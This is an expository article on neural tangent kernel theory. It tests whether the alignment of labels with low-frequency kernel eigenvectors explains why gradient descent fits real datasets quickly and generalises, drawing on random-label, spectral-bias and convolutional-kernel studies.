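# Do low-frequency kernel eigenvectors explain why real datasets are easy for gradient descent?

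## Gradient descent as a kernel method, and the claim to be tested

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs match known answers, called labels, on a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Modern networks have enough parameters to match almost any labels, even meaningless ones. Yet on photographs, handwritten digits and much other real data, they train quickly and then generalise, giving mostly correct answers on new examples. One proposed explanation comes from the theory of very wide networks, in which gradient descent learns some patterns in the labels much faster than others. The proposal is that the fast patterns are smooth functions of the input, and that real labels consist mostly of them.

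Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the puzzle famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random class. They did not change the images, networks or training settings. The table gives their results for four networks without weight decay or data augmentation, two standard aids to generalisation. Random guessing scores 10%.

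| Network | Parameters | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

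On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network trained on random labels fitted 95.2% of them and scored 0.11% on the test images. When trained on the true labels without regularisation, it scored 59.8%.

According to an older argument, a network generalises because training can reach only a limited set of functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that such a limit would have caused a high training error on the random labels, which did not happen. The difference between the two cases must therefore involve the labels, since nothing else changed.

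Networks also train more slowly on random labels than on true ones, but descriptions of the size of the slowdown differ. Zhang and colleagues put the extra training time at "only a small constant factor", and they concluded that whatever makes optimisation easy cannot be what makes networks generalise. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, called training on random labels much slower. They used one property of the labels to try to explain both the difference in speed and the generalisation.

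### The neural tangent kernel

When gradient descent corrects a network's output on one example, the outputs on other examples change too. Suppose a network with parameters w maps each input x to a single number f(w; x). The gradient ∇f(w; x) lists the rate at which the output at x changes with each parameter. If two inputs have gradients pointing in nearly the same direction, a step that raises the output at one also raises it at the other. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), measures this coupling as the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

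K(x, x′) = ∇f(w; x) · ∇f(w; x′)

For a linear model, f = w · x, the gradient with respect to w is x, so the kernel is x · x′. Another example is a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. If the hidden layer is infinitely wide and is the only layer trained, the kernel value for two inputs of length one at an angle θ is cos θ · (π − θ)/2π, the form that Arora and colleagues use. This value is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 at 60 degrees and zero at a right angle. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and the architecture determines how that similarity falls with distance.

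In a finite network, the score is called the empirical kernel, and it depends on the random starting weights and changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers widen, it approaches the infinite-width kernel, which depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the spread of the initial weights, and stays constant throughout training.

### Why each pattern decays at its own rate

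For n training examples, let f be the vector of the network's outputs, y the vector of labels, and r = f − y the residual. The loss is half the sum of squared errors, ½‖r‖², and K now stands for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training examples.

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(w; xⱼ). For a small step, the output at example i changes by the inner product of ∇f(w; xᵢ) with that parameter change, which is −η Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ. The labels do not move, so the residual changes by the same amount as the output:

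rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − ηK rₜ = (I − ηK) rₜ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If K stays fixed, every step multiplies the residual by the same matrix, and after t steps

rₜ = (I − ηK)ᵗ r₀.

Because K is symmetric, it has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ of length one. Each is a pattern of values over the training examples that K only rescales: K vᵢ = λᵢ vᵢ, with λᵢ the eigenvalue. So each step multiplies the part of the residual lying along vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ and mixes nothing into it from the other patterns. The total squared error is

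‖rₜ‖² = Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢ · r₀)².

Arora and colleagues use small starting weights to keep the network's initial outputs close to zero. Then r₀ is roughly −y, and the starting error along vᵢ is roughly (vᵢ · y)², the label power on that eigenvector. The error along vᵢ takes roughly 1/(ηλᵢ) steps to shrink substantially, so it shrinks fastest along the top eigenvectors, which have the largest eigenvalues.

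The effect appears with only two eigenvectors, a fast one with ηλ = 0.5 and a slow one with ηλ = 0.005. After 20 steps, the squared error along the fast eigenvector is 0.5⁴⁰ of its starting value, about a millionth of a millionth. Along the slow one it is 0.995⁴⁰, about 82%. If 90% of the labels' power is on the fast eigenvector, about 8% of the total squared error remains (0.1 × 0.82), compared with about 74% (0.9 × 0.82) if only 10% is.

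The measured advantage depends on the target error. Training reaches 10% of the initial error in 4 steps on the well-aligned labels and 220 steps on the badly aligned ones. Reaching 1% takes 230 and 449 steps. The ratio falls from more than 50 to about 2 because the same slow eigenvector limits both runs by then. This may partly explain why one group found that training slowed by only a small constant factor while another found that it slowed much more. However, the networks of Zhang and colleagues were not especially wide, so the formula may not describe them closely.

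If each label is +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, the expected label power is the same on every one of the n eigenvectors, so with 10,000 examples the top 100 hold about 1% of it on average. Arora and colleagues found that the true labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 have far more of their power on the top eigenvectors. This concentration is called label alignment.

Experiments directly support the decay formula itself. Jacot and colleagues used a network of width 10,000 to compute the leading eigenvectors for 512 MNIST digits, with eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. They then gave networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000 a target that differed from their initial outputs only along the second eigenvector. In theory, the error along that eigenvector should decay exponentially and no error should appear in any other direction. The widest networks came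 close to this behavior. Narrower ones deviated more and converged faster, probably because their kernels grew during training.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved that the fixed-kernel description becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide, if the weights are scaled to suit the width and the learning rate stays below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin and λmax are the kernel's smallest and largest eigenvalues. At ordinary widths or with large steps, the kernel can change substantially during training, which is known as feature learning. When it does, the formula no longer holds.

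### What "low-frequency" means

The derivation so far ranks patterns by eigenvalue. Showing that the large eigenvalues belong to smooth, low-frequency patterns takes a further argument, which Jacot and colleagues only hinted at. They described the directions with small eigenvalues as typically the "noisier" ones, and their example was a different kernel, the radial basis function kernel, whose small eigenvalues belong to high-frequency functions. The link is now part of a standard account. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes the leading eigenvectors as smooth, low-frequency modes, each of which a network learns in a number of steps proportional to 1/λ. The eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency with rectified linear units, but exponentially with infinitely smooth units, so networks with infinitely smooth units are prohibitively slow to learn high frequencies.

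In one variable, sin(x) has a lower frequency than sin(20x), and any reasonable function is a sum of such waves. A smooth function needs very little of the fast ones. More precisely, if a function has m well-behaved derivatives, its content at frequency k falls at least as fast as 1/kᵐ (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026, *Spectral methods*). Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to match the slow waves in a target before the fast ones.

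Other kinds of input need other definitions of frequency. For strings of bits, Belis and colleagues use parities instead of sine waves. A parity checks whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is even or odd, and the more bits it involves, the higher its frequency. The parity of all the bits has the highest frequency, because flipping any single bit reverses it. It can be written in one short line of code, but it is hard for networks to learn. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an introductory essay on the theory, therefore uses it to argue that networks' bias towards simplicity cannot be a bias towards short programs.

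Frequency is even harder to define for photographs. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Real photographs fill only a small, irregular part of that space, and no single system of waves fits that part naturally. One could measure how often the output changes along a line between two images, or treat the images as points on a sphere and use the waves defined on it. But one cannot define low frequency as "large eigenvalue", because the proposal would then be true by definition.

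Images create a second possible confusion, because they have frequencies of their own. Image frequency is how fast brightness varies across the pixels of one picture. It is low for a clear sky and high for a striped shirt. Function frequency is how fast the network's output varies as the whole picture changes. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, a function could add up the pixels on the black squares of a checkerboard with one-pixel squares and subtract those on the white squares. It would depend on the highest image frequencies, but it is linear in the pixels, so its function frequency is low. The sine of a thousand times the average brightness, by contrast, uses only the lowest image frequency, but its function frequency is high because its output swings widely when the picture brightens slightly.

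The proposal concerns function frequency, but image frequency also matters because it affects which inputs a kernel scores as similar. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) draws on earlier theory in which the kernels of convolutional networks generalise well when the labels depend on low frequencies and the images also have most of their content at low frequencies. Real photographs commonly meet both conditions, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

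### The four claims

The proposal joins four claims, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

1. Real labels lie mostly along the top eigenvectors. Evidence against this would be a real dataset whose true labels spread their power about as evenly as random ones. The comparison needs some care. In the MNIST experiment of Jacot and colleagues the top eigenvector was almost constant over the digits, and if half the labels are 0 and half are 1, half of their power lies on the constant pattern however they are assigned. A fair test uses random labels in the same proportions, or subtracts the average first.

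2. The top eigenvectors are low-frequency functions of the input. A top eigenvector that flips back and forth between neighbouring inputs would count against this, and so would a network that reliably learns fast oscillations before slow ones. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) contains a constructed case. It passes the inputs through sine functions whose random frequencies centre on a value μ. With μ at zero, low frequencies come first as usual. With μ away from zero, frequencies near μ come before the low ones. On this account the bias is towards the main directions of variation in the data as the network receives them, and low frequencies win only when those directions happen to be slow. The example shows that the claim is not a law for all inputs, and leaves open whether it holds for ordinary photographs.

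3. Networks of practical size, trained in practical ways, follow the kernel. This would fail if the kernel changed so much in training that its initial eigenvectors no longer predicted what the network learns first, or if trained networks did much better on test data than kernel regression, which fits the labels with the smoothest function by the kernel's own measure.

4. Alignment explains generalisation. Two problems with equal alignment and very different test errors would tell against it, as would good generalisation where alignment is poor. The 2025 study of feature learning gives some support from both sides. The NTK generalises on image classification, where its eigenvectors fit the labels, and fails on merged staircase functions, which are sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ whose terms build on one another and where the fit is missing. But claim 4 also has a problem that no measurement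 of alignment can settle by itself.

### Whether alignment only restates that similar inputs have similar labels

Suppose a training set has just two images, nearly identical, with a kernel value of 0.99 between them and 1 between each image and itself. This 2 × 2 kernel has one eigenvector in which both images have the same value, with eigenvalue 1.99, and another in which they have opposite values, with eigenvalue 0.01. Labels y₁ and y₂ have power (y₁ + y₂)²/2 on the first eigenvector and (y₁ − y₂)²/2 on the second. If similar images have similar labels, y₁ − y₂ is close to zero, so nearly all the power lies on the top eigenvector. The labels are then aligned with the kernel, without any other assumption about the data.

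Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that the difference between two labels is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. For two inputs at a small angle θ, the smaller eigenvalue of a deep, infinitely wide network's kernel then shrinks in proportion to θ, while the label power on its eigenvector is at most of order θ². In a larger dataset, a close pair of this kind produces at least one such eigenvector. They take this to predict the pattern they measured on CIFAR-10, where label power falls roughly as the square of the eigenvalue. However, the proof gives only an upper bound on the label power, and it covers only the eigenvectors that close pairs create. It does show that the alignment comes from nearby inputs having similar labels and owes very little to the network, since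 any kernel that treats nearby inputs as similar would give much the same result.

In the random-label experiments, Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on images of pure noise. Consistent with this reading, the networks began to fit these sooner than real photographs with random labels. The researchers suggested that this was because noise images lie further apart than photographs from the same class. In kernel terms, two similar photographs with different labels put power on a very small eigenvalue, and two noise images are seldom similar.

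So "real data are easy because their labels align with the top eigenvectors" may mean little more than "real data are easy because similar inputs have similar labels, and the network treats similar inputs alike". That is still a kind of explanation, and probably a true one. To add something, the eigenvectors have to help predict what the everyday statement cannot, such as how many examples a task will need or which of two kernels will do better on the same images. The everyday statement is also only partly true of photographs. Shifting a picture of a cat by a few pixels changes many of its pixel values but not its label, and a cat and a dog on the same lawn may be closer in pixel terms than two cats in different rooms. How well the kernel's measure of similarity matches the one behind the labels is an empirical question.

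The step from alignment to generalisation also needs its own argument. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations in which training picks the simplest or smoothest function that fits the data. They know of no theorem linking the simplicity of a single function to good generalisation, as classical theorems do for the simplicity of a class of functions. In their view, these explanations use the word "simplicity" in place of a theorem. A comparison by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this objection, because the kernel with the smaller-norm solution had the larger test error. They fitted the MNIST labels exactly with a kernel method, which picks the solution of smallest norm, and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

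Arora and colleagues prove a bound on the test error of a very wide two-layer network, and the bound is small when the labels align with the top eigenvectors. The proof shows that training on such labels barely moves the weights, so the trained network belongs to a small class of networks near the starting point. This is the classical kind of argument, and the objection largely doesn't apply to it. But the theorem assumes the alignment, and it holds only for networks wide enough for the kernel to stay nearly fixed.

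## Sine waves on a circle and functions on a sphere

Claim 2, that the top eigenvectors are low-frequency functions, is easiest to test where frequency has an agreed meaning. On a line or a circle, one can watch each sine wave appear in a network's output as it trains. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network six layers deep and 256 units wide to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the low-frequency waves first and the high-frequency ones last, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

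So the network does not simply start with whatever contributes most to the error. We would expect this from the decay formula, because each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, regardless of the error's size. But the experiment does not directly test the kernel account, because the network was fairly narrow and the researchers trained it with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. They also explained the result differently, arguing that a network needs large weights to produce fast oscillations and that weights grow only gradually in training.

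Computing the frequencies directly is too computationally demanding for images with 784 pixels, so Rahaman and colleagues took two classes of MNIST digits and added a wave to the labels. The wave depended only on the length of the image vector, roughly the amount of ink in the digit. A slow wave lowered the network's best score on held-out digits, but a fast wave hardly did, even when its amplitude was large, because the network had fitted the digits before it began to fit the wave. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) reports the same order for a convolutional classifier, whose boundary between the classes gained its higher-frequency variations only late in 10,000 epochs (passes through the data).

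### Why waves are the eigenfunctions

To connect these observations to the kernel, one needs its eigenfunctions. Take a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, each with a bias term, which is a trainable constant added to the unit's input. If only the hidden layer is trained and the inputs have length one, the infinite-width kernel depends only on the angle θ between two inputs:

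K(θ) = (cos θ + 1)(π − |θ|)/4π

Suppose four inputs sit at quarter turns around a circle. The kernel value is 1/2 between an input and itself, 1/8 between neighbours and zero between opposite points. Three of the four eigenvectors are easy to check by hand. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/4. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), one slow wave around the circle, has eigenvalue 1/2. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1/2 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 1/4, because each point's neighbours have the opposite sign and cancel part of its contribution.

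With many evenly spread points, the sum over neighbours becomes an integral. Applying the kernel to a wave of frequency k gives

∫ K(x − z) cos(kz) dz = cos(kx) ∫ K(u) cos(ku) du.

This follows from writing z as x + u and expanding cos(kx + ku). The part with sin(ku) integrates to zero because K takes the same value at u and −u. The remaining part is cos(kx) times a constant, which is the eigenvalue. The same holds for sin(kx), so the eigenfunctions are the waves of the Fourier series.

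On a sphere, spherical harmonics replace sine waves. A harmonic of frequency k is a polynomial of degree k in the coordinates. On a globe, height above the equatorial plane has frequency 1, and the product of two different coordinates has frequency 2. The Funk–Hecke theorem shows that spherical harmonics are the eigenfunctions of any kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs. When inputs have length one, this includes the infinite-width kernels of fully connected networks of any depth.

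The argument uses only the symmetry of the kernel and the even spread of the data, so it determines the eigenfunctions but not the order of their eigenvalues. A kernel that depends only on angle could still have its largest eigenvalue at frequency 7. To check whether low frequencies have the largest eigenvalues, one has to compute the integral of K(u) cos(ku) for each kernel.

### How learning time grows with frequency

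Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues of the kernel above. Up to a common scale, the eigenvalue λ for frequency k is 1/(π²k²) for odd k ≥ 3 and (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k ≥ 2. Both fall roughly as 1/k². The number of steps is proportional to 1/λ, so learning time grows roughly as k². A wave of frequency 9 therefore takes nine times as long to learn as a wave of frequency 3.

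They tested this by training networks on one wave at a time, with 1,001 points, until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. On a sphere in three dimensions, the theory gives k³ instead of k².

| Network | Inputs | Predicted growth of training time | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no bias (even frequencies only) | Circle | k² | k^2.15 |
| One hidden layer, with bias | Circle | k² | k^1.94 |
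| Five hidden layers | Circle | k² | k^1.94 |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers | Circle | k² | k^2.11 |
| One hidden layer, no bias (even frequencies only) | Sphere | k³ | k^2.74 |
| One hidden layer, with bias | Sphere | k³ | k^2.87 |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers | Sphere | k³ | k^3.13 |

The formula was derived for very wide networks with one hidden layer, and the deeper networks had only 256 units per layer, so the agreement is closer than the theory gives reason to expect. It also gives claim 3 some support, though only for simple networks on artificial data. A demonstration with two waves at once agrees less well with the formula. The network had fitted a wave of frequency 4 after 50 epochs but needed about 22,000 to fit the sum of that wave and one of frequency 14. That is about 440 times as long, while the two eigenvalues differ by a factor of only about 15. Part of the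 gap may come from a stricter standard for fitting the whole function.

Basri and colleagues also put their eigenvalues into the generalisation bound of Arora and colleagues. For a single wave of frequency k and n training examples, the bound on the test error is proportional to k/√n, so keeping the same guarantee when the frequency doubles takes four times as many examples. Basri and colleagues take these results as a reason why networks don't overfit. But when they left a gap in the training points, a deep network filled it with a slow wave instead of the more direct curve a person would draw, because the direct curve would have contained some high frequencies.

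Cao, Fang and colleagues proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) that a sufficiently wide network learns the target's component along each kernel eigenfunction at a rate controlled by the corresponding eigenvalue. This holds for any distribution of inputs on the sphere, given enough examples. A network too narrow to fit the whole target can still learn the target's components along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. In their experiments, inputs lay on a sphere in ten dimensions and the target combined harmonics of degree 1, 2 and 4. A network with 4,096 hidden units learned the harmonics in that order, even when the higher degrees had larger coefficients.

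### Odd frequencies without bias terms

Cao and colleagues left out degree 3 because their network had no bias terms, and Basri and colleagues had shown that a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms cannot represent any odd frequency above 1.

A single unit without a bias computes max(0, t), where t = w · x, and this equals t/2 + |t|/2. On the circle, t is a wave of frequency 1, and |t| contains only even frequencies because it has the same value at opposite points. No sum of these units can therefore produce frequency 3, 5 or 7. The eigenvalues of waves at these frequencies are exactly zero in the limit of unlimited data.

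A network can still match such a wave at a finite set of training points. Basri and colleagues fitted cos(3θ) at 51 points with 2,000 hidden units by adjusting only the output layer. The fit was perfect at the points but poor between them, because the network's output consisted entirely of even frequencies. When they trained the hidden layer by gradient descent instead, the network failed to fit the training points.

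Arora and colleagues use this network's kernel in their analysis. Its eigenfunctions are waves, as the symmetry requires, but cos(4θ) is easy to learn and the lower-frequency cos(3θ) is impossible to learn, so Claim 2 fails for this network. Adding bias terms restores the usual order, and in later calculations with a network of depth ten, all the frequencies were present even without bias terms. The exception therefore matters little for practical networks, but it shows that the low-frequency order depends on architectural details unrelated to smoothness.

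### Uneven data

Real data do not spread evenly over a circle or a sphere. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, studied a circle made of arcs, each with its own constant density p of training points. For the one-layer kernel with bias, they derived an equation for the eigenfunctions:

f″(x) = −p(x) f(x)/(πλ)

Within one arc, the eigenfunction is a wave with frequency √(p/πλ), where p is the data density and λ is the eigenvalue. It oscillates twice as fast where the data are four times as dense, so its frequency can vary around the circle even though it has a single eigenvalue.

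Rearranging the equation shows that the time to learn a wave of frequency κ in a region of density p is proportional to κ²/p. Basri and colleagues trained a network on arcs with densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and the training times differed by 1 : 1.96 : 3.89. Within each arc, the network still learned low-frequency waves before high-frequency ones, but between arcs the order can reverse. A wave of frequency 20 takes as long to learn as a wave of frequency 5 if its region is 16 times as dense, and less time if its region is denser still.

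This weakens one common argument for stopping training early, which is that it keeps the low-frequency signal in the labels and leaves out high-frequency noise. In sparse regions, the network learns even the low-frequency signal late, and by then it has fitted much of the noise in the dense regions. In one demonstration, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the low-frequency part of the target where data were sparse, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part where data were dense.

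The proof covers only piecewise constant densities on the circle. Basri and colleagues found similar eigenfunctions numerically for a smoothly varying density and for the kernel of a ten-layer network. For higher dimensions, they offer a conjecture. On a sphere with one hemisphere two, three or four times as dense as the other, the measured ratios of training time were 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99, lower than the conjecture predicts. They attribute the shortfall to the random sampling of points.

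Moderately uneven data does not seem to change the general order of learning. Cao and colleagues repeated their ten-dimensional experiment with three quarters of the data in one hemisphere, with stretched Gaussian clouds projected onto the sphere, and with mixtures of such clouds. The harmonics were no longer exact eigenfunctions, but the network still learned the low degrees faster. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) later proved a form of frequency bias for non-uniform data. The order is most likely to fail when data is strongly clustered, and the 2022 paper noted that most practical datasets are highly clustered.

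### Distance within an image

All the kernels so far belong to fully connected networks, for which the arrangement of the pixels makes no difference. A convolutional network first processes small patches of an image and then combines neighbouring patches, layer by layer. Xiao (2022) showed in *Eigenspace Restructuring* that this structure changes which functions have large eigenvalues.

Suppose the input is ten numbers, x₀ to x₉. The product x₀x₈ has degree 2 but combines two distant positions, while x₆x₇(x₆² − x₇²) has degree 4 but involves only neighbours. A fully connected network with d input numbers needs about dʳ examples to learn a polynomial of degree r, so it needs about 100 examples for the product and 10,000 for the degree-4 function. With a suitable convolutional network, the two can be about equally hard to learn.

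Xiao gives each function a learning index, the sum of a frequency part and a spatial part. The frequency part is the degree multiplied by a number that shrinks with the patch size. The spatial part measures the shortest set of connections joining the relevant patches to the network's output, so it is larger for distant patches. An eigenfunction with index L has an eigenvalue of order d^(−L). With dʳ examples, the kernel learns the functions whose index is below r.

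For a budget of d^2.8 examples, Xiao's formulas give the following limits on the degree of a function that joins two patches.

| Network | Highest degree, nearby patches | Highest degree, distant patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2 | 2 |
| One convolutional layer, patches of d^0.5 numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Three convolutional layers, same patches | 4 | 3 |
| Ten convolutional layers, patches of d^0.1 numbers | 17 | 9 |

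The results of a test with 256 input numbers and about 328,000 examples matched the theory closely in most respects. A fully connected network with four hidden layers learned the functions of degree 1 and 2 but none of higher degree. Of the three architectures, only the one with four convolutional layers learned a short-range function of degree 5. In that network's kernel, a medium-range function of degree 3 has a larger eigenvalue than a long-range function of degree 2, so the order of the functions by eigenvalue differs from their order by frequency.

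The trained network departed from frequency order even further than its kernel. The long-range function of degree 2 and the short-range function of degree 5 have the same index. Kernel regression learned the degree-2 function faster, but stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step on a random part of the data, learned the degree-5 function faster. It also learned a degree-4 function with a higher index before the degree-2 one. Xiao had not expected this and suspected that the training method caused it. The theory also assumes that the patches vary independently and evenly, which is far from true of photographs, where neighbouring patches usually look alike.

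### Inputs that put a middle frequency first

In the constructed case from *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, a single number x passes through a layer of sine functions, sin(wx + b), before it reaches a fully connected network. The frequencies w scatter around μ with spread σ, and the similarity between two inputs is then

exp(−σ²(x − x′)²/2) · cos(μ(x − x′)).

This depends only on the difference x − x′, so its eigenfunctions are waves, by the same argument as on the circle. The eigenvalue at frequency ω is proportional to

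exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²).

With μ = 10 and σ = 2, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is more than 100,000 times the eigenvalue at frequency zero. But if μ is nonzero and no larger than σ, the two humps in the formula merge into one, and the lowest frequency still has the largest eigenvalue.

The result applies to very deep and even wider networks with smooth units, such as sine or tanh, and carefully scaled starting weights. For small inputs, the NTK of such a network becomes nearly proportional to the similarity matrix of the inputs. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, who constructed the case, compared the two matrices numerically in sine and tanh networks and found that they agreed closely, but the order of learning is a prediction from the eigenvalue formula.

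The reversal is less strange given that the network's inputs are the outputs of the sine layer, not x itself. Each input already oscillates in x at a frequency near μ, so a wave of frequency μ is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. The wave is therefore an almost linear function of those inputs, even though it varies quickly with x.

### What "low-frequency" can mean for photographs

Rahaman and colleagues found a similar effect without any sine layer. They bent the circle into a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained networks on waves along it, with frequencies from 20 to 200. The networks learned the fast waves more easily when the flower had more petals. On a flower with 20 petals, for example, distance from the centre rises and falls 20 times along the curve, so it has frequency 20 there, although it is a very simple function of the plane. A frequency therefore means little unless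 we know whether it is measured along the data or through the space around them.

An evenly covered sphere is a poor model for photographs, which vary far more in some directions than in others. Scaled to length one, CIFAR-10 images lie on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, which has about 4.7 million independent harmonics of degree 2. Cao and colleagues point out that one cannot expect to learn more independent components than there are examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If photographs covered the sphere evenly, a kernel of this kind could learn little beyond linear functions of the pixels. Because they do not, a useful measure of frequency has to account for how much the images vary in each direction.

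One way around the problem is to let a kernel define frequency. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) describes spectral bias relative to the eigenfunctions of a chosen operator, with larger eigenvalues counting as lower frequencies. In another MNIST experiment, Rahaman and colleagues similarly ranked patterns by the eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel. The network fitted the true labels by about step 200 and the higher-frequency noise later. This shows that the network and the Gaussian kernel favour similar patterns, but not that those patterns vary slowly.

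A real test on photographs needs a measure of frequency that does not come from the network's kernel. It could be the degree of a polynomial in the pixels, weighted by how much the images vary in each direction, or the rate at which the output changes from one image to another. Either way, the results on circles and spheres suggest at most that top eigenfunctions vary slowly along the main directions of variation in the network's inputs. Dense clusters of inputs can still move functions with fast local variation higher in the eigenvalue order, and convolutional layers can do the same for functions that depend on complicated patterns within a small part of the image.

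## True and random labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Claim 1, that real labels lie mostly along the top eigenvectors, is easier to test on images than claim 2 because it needs no definition of frequency. The test only requires projecting the labels onto the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix K. Arora and colleagues did this for the first two classes of MNIST (the digits 0 and 1) and of CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and cars). They took 10,000 training images from each dataset, scaled every image to length one, and labelled one class +1 and the other −1.

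Their network has one hidden layer of m = 10,000 rectified linear units and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ · x).

Each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Gradient descent changes only the hidden weights wᵣ, which start as random numbers with standard deviation κ = 0.01. The infinite-width kernel of this network has the entries

Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ · xⱼ) × (π − arccos(xᵢ · xⱼ))/2π.

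This is the angle formula from the introduction, written with inner products. The first factor is the inner product of the two images. The second is the probability that a unit with random weights is active for both images.

Arora and colleagues compared three sets of labels on the same images. The true labels had large projections on the kernel's top eigenvectors, while random labels had nearly equal projections on all eigenvectors. The third set was the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the worst case in theory. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, training was fastest on the true labels, slower on the random ones and extremely slow on the worst-case ones. The worst-case labels are a useful control because they are not random, and the network learns them slowly because of their direction.

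The classes in CIFAR-10 are equal in size, so the near-constant top eigenvector cannot inflate the alignment of the true labels, as it could if the classes were unbalanced. The MNIST experiment is a mild test, though, because zeros and ones are among the easiest digits to tell apart.

The theory behind the experiment is the decay formula with an explicit error margin ε. After t steps, the length of the residual is

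√( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢ · y)² ) ± ε.

The proof requires a width of order n⁷/(λmin⁴ κ² δ⁴ ε²), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With n = 10,000 and κ = 0.01, n⁷/κ² is 10³². For ε = 1, which is 1% of the residual's starting length, the theorem requires more than 10³² hidden units, up to an unspecified constant, and the network had 10⁴. The proof also requires a learning rate of order λmin/n², which is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹ here, and the experiment used 0.001. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiment. The observed order of the three training speeds is separate evidence that the formula describes wide two-layer networks far outside the range of the proof.

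### A complexity measure computed before training

The same calculation shows how far the weights have to move to fit a set of labels. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output at the training images, so that K = JJᵀ. With initial outputs of zero, the residual after t steps is −(I − ηK)ᵗy, and the next step moves the weights by ηJᵀ(I − ηK)ᵗy. Summing this geometric series over all steps gives a total movement of JᵀK⁻¹y. Its squared length is

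yᵀK⁻¹JJᵀK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ.

Fitting a given amount of label power on an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.001 therefore adds 1,000 times as much to the squared movement as fitting it on one with eigenvalue 1.

Arora and colleagues combine this with a classical argument. Consider all the networks whose weights lie within a distance B of the starting point. On average, the best of them can match random signs on n examples only to a degree of about B/√(2n), a quantity known as the Rademacher complexity. Twice this number bounds the gap between training and test loss. Setting B² = yᵀK⁻¹y gives their complexity measure:

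√(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n)

Adding a term that shrinks as n grows makes it an upper bound on the test loss and, for labels of ±1, on the share of test images that the network misclassifies. One can compute it from the training set without training a network. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, a review by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), interprets the bound to mean that a network generalises well only if the target has little power in the directions with small eigenvalues.

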